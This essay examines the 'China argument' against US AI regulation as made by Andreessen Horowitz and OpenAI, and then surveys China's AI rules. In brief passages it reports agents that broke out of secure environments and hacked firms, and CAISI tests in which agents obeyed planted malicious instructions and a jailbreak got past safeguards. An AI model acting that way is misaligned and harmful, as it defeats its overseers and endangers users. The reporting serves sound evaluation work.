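# How US AI companies and accelerationists use China to argue against regulation

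## The argument, and how Andreessen Horowitz makes it

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 legislators, companies and campaigners have argued over whether it needs one. By late March 2026, state legislatures had put forward more than 1,600 AI-related proposals for the year, according to the startup advocacy group Engine in *Digesting Trump's AI wishlist for Congress*. Knapp (2026), of the campaign group the Alliance for Secure AI, pressed Congress for a federal framework. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Companies, investors and politicians who oppose such rules often respond by pointing to China. Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, described AI leadership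 in *Trump sees the China threat* as a race against China that depends on smart policy and not on government control.

Call this the China argument: regulating American AI developers would let China overtake the United States, so the country should regulate them lightly or not at all. Some of the people who make it are accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and think slowing it is the greater danger. The investor Marc Andreessen embraced the word in 2023 and defined it, in a passage that Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quoted, as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development." But one need not be an accelerationist to use the China argument. A company that merely prefers one national rulebook to fifty can use it too. Nor does everyone accept that China is the danger to worry about. Hyams (2026), in *The real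 AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, turned the charge around and urged the two countries to treat AI safety as a shared priority. (Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI guardrails.)

### Four premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The American lead over China in AI is narrow.
2. Regulation would slow American developers by enough to matter.
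3. China will not accept comparable limits on its own developers.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harms that regulation prevents.

Therefore the United States should regulate its AI developers lightly or not at all.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. If the US led by many years, it could accept some delay. If the rules added only a few days of paperwork for developers, they wouldn't change who leads. If China regulated its own developers just as strictly, both countries would slow down and their order would stay the same. And if the harms were grave enough, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, preventing them might be worth losing some ground to China.

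Whether regulation would end the American lead depends on how large the lead is and how much the rules would delay American developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters; a closed model stays on its maker's computers.) Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the estimate roughly indicates the gap between the two countries in that one skill. If the lead is that size, a rule that delayed American developers by two weeks would change little, but a year's delay would give China the lead.

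Advocates more often point to a single impressive Chinese release. The standard example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A newer one is the open-weight model Kimi K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says it squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Such releases are decent evidence that Chinese developers are close to American ones, but they aren't evidence of how regulation affects American developers.

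Few advocates state all four premises in one place. Most focus on how bad a Chinese lead would be, or on how close China has come, and assume the rest. Their conclusions range from no new AI regulation to regulation by Congress but not the states. Andreessen's firm has taken positions near both ends of that range at different times.

### Andreessen's essay of 2023

Marc Andreessen led the team that wrote Mosaic, the first easy-to-use graphical web browser, and later co-founded Netscape (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He then co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that they grow. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023).

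Most of the essay is not about China. Andreessen goes through five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four. He argues that AI won't kill everyone because it is mathematics and code, owned and controlled by people, and has no goals of its own. He accepts the last fear, but thinks existing criminal law and the use of AI for defence can deal with it.

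The final risk Andreessen describes is China, which he calls "probably the scariest" of them. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for "authoritarian population control, full stop," and intends to spread it abroad through its 5G networks, its Belt and Road loans and consumer apps like TikTok. He concludes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance," a line others have since repeated. As a remedy, he proposes what he describes as Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose."

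Andreessen then proposes a five-part plan. Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but must not obtain rules that shield them from competitors. Startups should do the same, without government help and without facing government-protected rivals. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments and companies should work together to use AI defensively. And the country should put its private sector, its scientists and its governments behind American and Western dominance in AI, "including ultimately inside China itself." Andreessen therefore wants the government to sponsor AI but not to regulate it. In 2023, his warning about big companies applied to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was recommending licences for AI systems above a certain capability, as Fortune (2023) noted.

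The essay supports the four premises unevenly. Andreessen states forcefully that a Chinese lead would be terrible, but he doesn't measure the American lead. He treats regulation as a disadvantage for the country without describing any rule or how much it would slow anyone. He infers from China's ambitions that it would not hold back, and in this passage he does not mention that China regulates AI too.

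The claim Andreessen argues hardest, that a Chinese lead would be worse than the harms regulation prevents, depends on his earlier argument, which set most of those harms at zero. Someone who shares his view of Beijing but sees a one in twenty chance of an AI catastrophe would not reach his conclusion so easily. Hyams points to reports from 2026 of AI agents that acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the risk on the ground that software has no goals, though they don't show that AI will kill anyone.

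### What happens when someone mentions China

A month after the essay, Andreessen described on Joe Rogan's podcast how officials in Washington respond to the argument. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he described having two conversations with the "exact same person." In the first, about technology companies at home, he said the government dislikes the companies and wants to damage them, while the companies try to repair the relationship. When the conversation turns to China, he said, the same official wants American AI and American technology companies to succeed, because "we need to beat the Chinese."

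If the account is right, mentioning China leads an official to see an AI company as a national asset instead of a suspect. Anyone lobbying against a rule then has a reason to bring up China, whether or not the rule has much to do with it. We would therefore expect to hear the argument often even if it were weak, so its frequency is little evidence of its quality.

Andreessen may sincerely believe the argument. Someone who thought Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI would also raise it at every meeting and be pleased to see it work. Andreessen told the story in public and said it gave him hope that Americans would start to think beyond their own borders. The story also doesn't show whether the argument is true. Officials may change their tone because China is a relevant consideration that they had neglected. The story is also one man's recollection, and he names no officials. The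 official in the story wants American companies to beat Chinese ones but skips the question of whether a particular safety rule would stop them from doing so.

### Perault's post and the patchwork of state laws

By 2024 the firm had built a lobbying programme around the general alarm. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the chief threat to "Little Tech," their name for startups, and linked startups' success to American technological supremacy. The firm published its fullest version of the China argument on 4 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, uses the Chinese model to argue for a division of labour between Congress and the states.

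Perault starts with DeepSeek as a warning. Policymakers were calling it a new Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. Perault argues that Texas and California did not make space policy when the country set out to win that race, and that AI is a similar challenge, so Congress and the White House should set AI policy. The comparison is limited because the space programme was a government project that Congress paid for, whereas the question in AI is what private companies owe the public. Someone can also agree that AI policy is a national matter and still want strict national rules.

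Perault then warns of a patchwork, the standard word for state laws that differ from one another. He asks the reader to imagine a messaging company that had to offer one version of its app in Florida and another in California, so that a traveller from Pennsylvania would find the app changing at each state line. If even a handful of states adopted diverging rules for AI models, he writes, companies might find it hard to offer their products across the country, and development might slow. He argues that startups would suffer most, because some have no full-time lawyer and must pull engineers off the product to work on compliance. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers and can assign engineers to the task. American products would then get worse, in his account, and users would get their AI from other countries, potentially including China and Russia. He cites DeepSeek as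 evidence that this is already "our current reality."

Perault does not estimate the burden in hours, costs or months of delay, and he gives no example of a state law that had slowed an American developer. This omission matters most when he returns to DeepSeek. The model's success showed that a Chinese company could compete with American ones, but it supports his argument only if state rules had held the American companies back, and he does not argue that they had. He also assumes that the rules would burden American suppliers and not Chinese ones. In principle, a state law on AI products covers any company that offers them in the state, wherever it is based, though the law would be hard to enforce against a foreign firm or against a model that people have already downloaded.

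Harm to startups also does not necessarily weaken the US in its race with China. Perault himself says large companies can manage a patchwork of state laws. If the American lead depends on those companies, rules that hurt startups reduce competition at home and affect the lead only indirectly. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) partly answered this a month later in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, their advice to the White House, where they wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups. But that is true only if companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic count as startups, and those companies have lawyers. Legislators could also resolve much of the complaint by exempting small developers, while still letting states regulate AI.

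The post ends by proposing that Congress make the law on the design, construction and performance of AI models, while states go on enforcing their laws on consumer protection, civil rights, crime and antitrust when someone uses AI to do harm. The legal tool for this is federal preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a whole subject. Preemption determines only who writes the rules, so Congress can replace state AI laws with a strict standard, a mild one or nothing.

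Perault mentions the last possibility, a moratorium on state regulation for a set period while researchers gather data, and sees benefits in it. Later in 2025, in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, he confirmed that the firm had backed the moratorium that Congress debated that summer but did not pass. While a moratorium runs and Congress has not legislated, "federal rules only" means that nobody is regulating how developers build models.

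The firm's introduction to the same conversation warns of more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, many of them aimed at how developers build models. Its guest Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who shares the firm's view of the states' role, put the number near 1,100 but judged that the "vast majority" were narrow and dealt with local matters that belong to the states. This is awkward for the patchwork complaint, because the two sides disagree about only a small share of the bills. The firm adds that China is "moving fast to standardize and scale." By that description, China's advantage is having uniform rules, which is different from having few rules.

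Preemption has since moved to the centre of the federal debate. President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI framework in December 2025, and the White House published legislative proposals on 20 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) summarises the proposals, which aim to promote American dominance in AI and override certain state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a House draft from one Democrat and one Republican would preempt state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft would override state laws and give the federal government the power to block a model. So a politician can accept Perault's whole argument about the patchwork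 and still favour heavier regulation than he proposes. None of these proposals had become law by the November 2026 midterms. After the elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork to last but thought a federal standard possible.

### The firm's plan for Congress, and its stake

In December 2025 the firm gathered its positions into nine parts, in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. It wants Congress to:

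- punish harmful uses of AI under existing law, and fill any gaps;
- protect children, with parental consent for users under 13;
- guard against catastrophic cyber and national security risks;
- set a national transparency standard for models;
- lead on model development, and leave harmful use to the states;
- train workers and students;
- invest in computing power, data and energy;
- fund research;
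- use AI in government services.

The firm has moved some distance from the 2023 essay. It now suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including helping with biological or nuclear attacks and evading human control, which Andreessen had treated as superstition. It also accepts that developers of the more powerful models should publish basic facts: who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. These duties are light, though, and the firm does not propose letting the testing office stop a release.

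The firm also never names China in the Roadmap, writing only that the United States "must win the global AI race." The intended audience may explain this, since the firm presents the Roadmap as a compromise for both parties. In the advice to the White House nine months earlier, Ramaswamy and colleagues had warned of surrendering American leadership to "other countries, particularly China." They had also named one concrete Chinese advantage, a government effort to create jobs labelling data for AI companies. Lighter regulation in the United States would not match that public investment.

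The firm named China again in April 2026, when it posted *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, featuring its other founder. Its complaint there is about secrecy. While the Biden administration favoured closed models, the firm writes, Chinese developers took over open-source AI through DeepSeek, which it says now runs inside every major American company and university lab, though it gives no source for "every". In 2023 Andreessen feared that Beijing would sell surveillance technology to other governments. The firm now worries that Chinese models carry Chinese values in their parameters and will shape how people's devices describe the Tiananmen Square massacre or free speech. This is an argument for American open-weight models and against rules that would restrict them. It has little bearing on other rules, such as a duty on the makers of closed models to report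 safety incidents.

Andreessen Horowitz makes its money from the companies that such rules would govern. The firm acknowledges this in the Roadmap, where it says that its funds run for 10 to 20 years and argues that unsafe or misleading products would hurt its founders and investors. In a more critical account, *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Johnston (2026) reports that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on elections) and successfully pushed for the executive order against state AI laws.

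In his 2023 essay, Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into true believers and profiteers, but conceded that impugning their motives was not enough and that their arguments had to be considered "on their merits." The critic Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, pointed out that Andreessen never questioned his own motives. By the same fair rule, his firm's stake in the outcome does not make the China argument wrong, but it does affect how much to take on the firm's word. So far the firm has offered only its word on what state laws cost startups, though as an investor in AI startups it is unusually well placed to ask them about compliance costs.

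## OpenAI's version: Altman's 2024 op-ed and the 2025 submission to the White House

OpenAI came to the China argument later than Andreessen Horowitz and at first in milder terms. On 25 July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an opinion piece in the Washington Post called "Who will control the future of AI?" He argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would lead and use it to "cement and expand their power." He wrote that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Altman thought the United States was ahead but could not count on staying there, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up. He noted that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030.

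In extracts that Axios (2024) published, Altman predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would keep a close hold on its benefits in science, health and education. They would force American and other companies to hand over user data, and find new ways to spy on their own citizens or build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

Altman then made four requests. He wanted companies and the government to develop better defences against hackers who might steal training data or a model's weights (its trained parameters). He wanted the United States to build far more data centres and power plants. He called for a "commercial diplomacy" policy, with clear rules on chip exports, foreign investment and what other countries may host in their data centres. He also wanted new ways to set global norms for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN,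 the body that coordinates internet domain names. He added that setting these norms would require the United States to maintain a dialogue with China.

Altman argued in the op-ed that America's lead in AI was insecure and that losing it would be terrible. He didn't explicitly argue against regulation or claim that safety rules would end that lead, and some of his requests would give the government more to do. Critics saw self-interest in the op-ed. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found an undertone that the industry should regulate itself, and quoted the analyst Scott Bade, who thought Altman wanted to make AI companies a "national champion" that the government would subsidise. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for mandatory safety rules, replied in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* that cybersecurity and export controls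 were worthwhile but insufficient.

Altman's message changed mostly in emphasis after 2023. He recommended licences that year, and The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023) reports that he told a conference in Beijing that China should play a key role in shaping safety guardrails. A year later, licences were no longer among his main requests, and he presented China chiefly as a rival, though one to keep talking to. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Altman called it "critically important" that the US keep its lead in AI "with democratic values," Fortune (2024) reported. He shifted again in September 2026, when he supported a slower pace.

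### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Much of Altman's case concerns how authoritarian governments treat their own people, but a government can repress its own population without threatening anyone else's. Americans would need to know whether China is aggressive toward other countries, and its being autocratic doesn't settle that, since democracies have started wars and some dictatorships have left other countries alone. An AI race could also easily lead to what political scientists call a security dilemma, because both countries' militaries want the technology. In a security dilemma, one country arms for defence, its rival takes this for aggression and arms too, and both end up less safe.

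The best answer is that a state with far better cyberweapons than its neighbours could coerce them whatever its intentions are today, so the threat abroad need not be inferred from repression at home. China might want to use that power in at least one dispute, since it claims Taiwan and has not ruled out force. Domestic politics matters to this threat because, without free elections, courts or newspapers, fewer people could stop a leader who decided to use such weapons. Repression is also a harm in itself, even if most of its victims are Chinese.

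This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But how much safety at home to give up for it depends on how large a Chinese lead would be, how long it would last and which capabilities it would cover. Altman's claim that there is "no third option" leaves out those differences. The two countries might stay roughly level for years, or compete in most things while agreeing to restrict a few dangerous uses. His own proposal for international norms, with China in the conversation, is a modest third option.

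### State laws and "regulatory arbitrage"

By the following spring OpenAI was using China to argue against particular laws. On 13 March 2025 Christopher Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) argued that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing," although he rated its R1 model no better than several American ones. He wanted to protect people's access to AI from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy."

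Lehane's list of China's strategic advantages included the "regulatory arbitrage" that he wrote individual American states were creating by seeking to pass their own AI laws. He meant that a state can enforce its law more easily against a company in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou, so the law would burden American developers and largely spare their Chinese rivals. This differs from the phrase's usual meaning, in which a company moves to wherever the rules are loosest.

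Lehane was right about enforcement, but the same is true of tax and employment law, and few people conclude that the country should drop those. The imbalance is also smaller than it looks, because a California business that builds a product on a Chinese model is still subject to California law. Legislators could also even out the burden by restricting Chinese models. Lehane himself suggested that countries wanting the freest access to American AI might have to ban Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. He was vague about the size of the burden, saying that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements and "may" weaken training data.

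Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, cited the R Street Institute, a think tank, which had counted 741 a week earlier. Both numbers cover proposals on all AI issues, including discrimination. Lehane spelled out a much narrower legal protection, the preemption of state rules on "frontier model security," meaning rules about the dangers of the most capable models. His example was California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that bill in September 2024, so it had not slowed anyone down. Rules of this kind also address the gravest harms, and it is hardest to argue that losing ground to China would be worse than those.

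Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to take over the regulation of model development for every company, while OpenAI offered preemption of state rules as a reward for joining a "purely voluntary" partnership with the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would test their models on government premises and keep officials informed about risks. In return, they would also get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from liability. A few pages earlier, Lehane had listed among the principles of "democratic AI" that developers should have freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" and being accountable when they don't. But he did not set a standard that companies would have to meet to keep the partnership's benefits.

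### Copyright

The submission's boldest claim is that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies lose fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Developers train models on huge collections of text, much of it under copyright, and many authors and publishers have sued. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would have unfettered access to such data whatever American law required.

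Part of this argument is persuasive, because a strict American rule would not stop a Chinese developer from training on an American novel and so would protect the novelist from only some of the copying. Lehane went further and said creators would gain little protection. But they could gain money, because American companies might have to pay for licences.

The leap to a lost race is much weaker. Losing fair use would mean paying for some works and doing without others, which falls well short of having no data. Courts had not taken fair use away, either. When Lehane wrote, most of the lawsuits were unresolved, as Meyer noted, though Thomson Reuters had just won a case against a legal AI startup. And Lehane's own account of AI progress suggests a milder outcome. He stated that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

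intelligence ≈ log(resources)

If intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, halving the resources lowers it by log 2, and the next doubling restores it. Copyrighted text is only one of those resources. Some of it may be hard to replace, and the formula is rough, but it implies that more computing power could partly offset the loss. Lehane said that OpenAI had found a way to improve models by using more compute when they answer questions, which doesn't require new training text.

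In 2024, GZERO Media quoted the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who saw a double standard in Altman's op-ed. She said he worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI but ignored the people those companies had taken it from.

### Power lines and purchasing

Lehane also used the rivalry with China to argue for more government help. He warned that investors' money would flow to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) if Washington did not act quickly. He asked for tax credits, loans and government guarantees for data centres, and for a national programme of power lines and pipelines. He also suggested exempting some projects from environmental review on grounds of national security. He argued that federal agencies should buy more AI, partly because China had ambitious targets for using it in administration and the military. He proposed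 a fast track for approving AI products that could favour American companies whose own model ranked in the top 20 of a recognised test, a requirement OpenAI would have met comfortably.

Unlike the passage on state laws, these passages give figures. Lehane says new transmission lines can take ten years or more. Federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. If a lead of some months is at stake, delays like these matter, and removing them would help American developers without changing any AI safety rule.

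In its summary of the submission, OpenAI (2025) presented the proposals as a package that would strengthen America's lead, but it's possible to accept some and reject others. Someone who agrees with everything Lehane wrote about China could support the power lines and still want authors paid and frontier models regulated. Lehane himself supported regulation where he thought it would hurt China. He wanted to keep strict controls on advanced chip exports to the country and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips abroad.

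### Is DeepSeek state-controlled?

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available." He gave mainly legal grounds, arguing that Chinese law requires the company to comply with demands for user data and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. The strength of the evidence for state control depends on what "control" means.

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Griessel (*Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, 2026). The company took no outside investment until June 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's letter. Jiang (*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026) reported that Liang put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised in that round, and that a state chip fund did not lead it, contrary to earlier speculation.

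In its second round, that autumn, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion. State investors supplied 27 per cent of it, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes registration records that list China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, among the investors.

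The new shareholders hold 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek through a vehicle that gives them no votes (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). If they all paid the same price, the state investors among them own a little under 5 per cent of the company. In the first round, all the outside money except the national AI fund's went into a partnership that also gives investors no votes and is managed by Liang, who still runs DeepSeek. The fund's stake of about 980 million yuan was roughly a quarter of one per cent of the company.

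Evidence of subsidy is patchier. In a November 2026 report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute were helping leading Chinese developers to sustain heavy losses. This claim is about the developers as a group and doesn't establish what DeepSeek was receiving in March 2025, when its known funding came from a hedge fund. State investment also isn't necessarily a subsidy if the state pays the same price as private investors. Cheap compute from the government would be a subsidy, as would the tax credits and loans that OpenAI requested in the same letter.

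Lehane's argument was well supported on legal compulsion. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* explains that China's intelligence laws authorise the party to obtain data from companies based in the country. A Chinese company has little prospect of refusing. American authorities can also demand data from OpenAI, but OpenAI can challenge those demands before independent judges.

There is little evidence that Chinese officials tell DeepSeek what to build or release. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," but that goal applies to the whole industry. The committee also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If Beijing ordered such a restriction and DeepSeek withheld a model as a result, that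 would be much stronger evidence of control.

So calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" was an overstatement in March 2025. It was subject to state orders, which was reason enough for a power company to avoid its app. But even complete state control would only be a reason to keep DeepSeek's products out of sensitive places, and would have no obvious bearing on whether California should regulate OpenAI.

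### What changes when the model is downloaded

Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's users give up their "privacy and security." Whether they do depends on how they use it. Someone who types into DeepSeek's own app sends the text to the company, which collects a large amount of user data. But DeepSeek cannot remotely change a copy of the model that someone has downloaded, and that copy need not send anything to China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, ran its own copy of the model on cloud-based chips for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

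The reply is that a developer can train flaws into a model before releasing it, and that every copy inherits them. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that businesses can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into products that don't disclose its origin, while it keeps its original behaviour. CAISI had already found serious weaknesses in 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three results that bear on this:

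- Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times likelier than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.
- With a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
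- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives.

These results support Lehane's warning about building on DeepSeek in critical systems, since a business that runs the weights on its own computers still gets the weaknesses. They don't show sabotage, because a hurried developer with little interest in safety training could produce the first two results without any instruction from Beijing. The third could come from China's rules on what AI may say, or from the model's training text. Ordinary tests might miss a deliberately hidden flaw, so a clean result would not fully reassure a cautious buyer.

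CAISI's measurements also give reasonable support to Lehane's claim that the American lead was not wide, but they show less clearly that it was narrowing. In 2025 the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind." In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and reported that American models tended to lead Chinese ones by roughly that much.

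### OpenAI's later account of DeepSeek

In February 2026 OpenAI gave Congress a different explanation for how DeepSeek had kept up. In a memo to the House select committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers through distillation, which means using an existing model's answers or judgments to train a new one (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored topics such as Taiwan, and warned that safeguards often disappear when someone copies a model's abilities this way (Taipei Times, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI was making the same accusation against Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3.

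OpenAI did not turn against open-weight models in general. In July it joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter against "premature restrictions" on such models, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides of that debate.

If the distillation charge is right, part of DeepSeek's progress came from American models, and American state laws had nothing to do with that part. OpenAI could slow such copying by policing its accounts better, and the government could punish the companies that do it, but relief from a California safety rule would not help. The charge is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position on copyright. The company had asked for the freedom to learn from other people's work without their permission, yet it objected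 when a rival learned from its own. OpenAI can answer that its terms of service forbid distillation and that the result competes directly with its products. Some authors and publishers suing AI companies make much the same complaint about chatbots.

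## What these statements say about Chinese regulation, and what China requires

The third premise of the China argument is that China will not accept comparable limits on its own developers. This is a claim about Chinese law and policy, but the people who rely on it mostly don't describe that law.

In OpenAI's submission to the White House, Lehane mentions Chinese law only to say that it requires DeepSeek to hand over user data. His section on copyright describes the European Union's opt-outs for rights holders and a similar change that the British government was considering. He cites no Chinese rule in that section, and predicts that China's developers will have "unfettered access to data."

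These documents treat Chinese regulation in roughly three ways. The first is to say that China has no rules that matter, as Lehane does about training data. The second is to say that China controls AI only for political ends. Lehane's remarks on DeepSeek fit this description, as does Andreessen's 2023 essay, which warns about population control. The third is to leave Chinese rules out entirely, as Perault does in his post.

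Lehane's two descriptions of China can both be true, since a government could police what chatbots say and ignore where their training data comes from. Perault doesn't make a false claim by omitting China's rules, but someone who read only his post would think that American developers, unlike Chinese ones, had rules to worry about.

US AI companies and accelerationists rarely acknowledge Chinese rules, and do so only indirectly. Andreessen's firm came close in 2025 when it said that China was moving fast to standardise. Altman told a Beijing audience in 2023 that China should help shape safety guardrails, which at least implies that it can regulate.

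### The rules since 2022

Beijing has regulated AI in stages, as Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, recounts. The main steps are these:

| In force from | Subject | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Examine how their algorithms work, give users some control over them, and protect workers, children and older people |
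| January 2023 | Synthetic media | Verify users' identities, keep records, and identify material that people could mistake for real |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Use lawful training data, pass a security assessment, and file their algorithms with the state |
| September 2025 | Labelling | Put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the file's metadata |
| November 2025 | National standard for generative AI | Sample training data and test the model's answers against a list of risks |
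| July 2026 | AI companions | Detect distress and dependence, and limit excessive use |

The 2023 measures matter most for chatbots. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid them to generate content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The same article requires companies to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age or health, and to respect privacy and intellectual property. The measures also hold a company responsible, as the producer, for the content its model generates.

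The November 2025 standard turns these general duties into tests. It is formally a recommendation, but its drafters meant it to support filing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The organisations that drafted the standard include Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and DeepSeek.

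### One chatbot, from training to release

A Hangzhou company that plans to offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public isn't subject to the 2023 measures while it is only building the model. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023), in *平衡与发展*, noted that regulators added this exemption after public comments on their draft, and that it greatly reduced the burden at the development stage. The measures don't require the company to get permission to train a model of any size.

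For a company that plans a launch, the exemption is less generous than it looks. Article 7 requires providers to train on data from lawful sources, and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. The company therefore has to keep records from the start. Under the standard, it should sample each source before collecting from it, and drop the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." It should sample the data again after collecting it.

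The standard also covers tests of the model itself. Its reference method calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse, including some on China's political system and history. Presumably the regulators foresaw that a cautious developer would otherwise train its model to decline any question about China.

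Before launch, a company must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing under Article 17 if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot would almost certainly count. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls these steps a licensing requirement, which no other country had at the time. Zhang, a law professor, also cites Chinese lawyers who found the assessment slow and notably more stringent than the usual ones for online services.

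After the launch, the company must label images and video, stop illegal output and report it to the authorities, and take complaints from the public. Under the standard, it should also have staff monitor the service and do a new safety assessment after each important update. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. If the company refuses to correct a violation, they can suspend the service.

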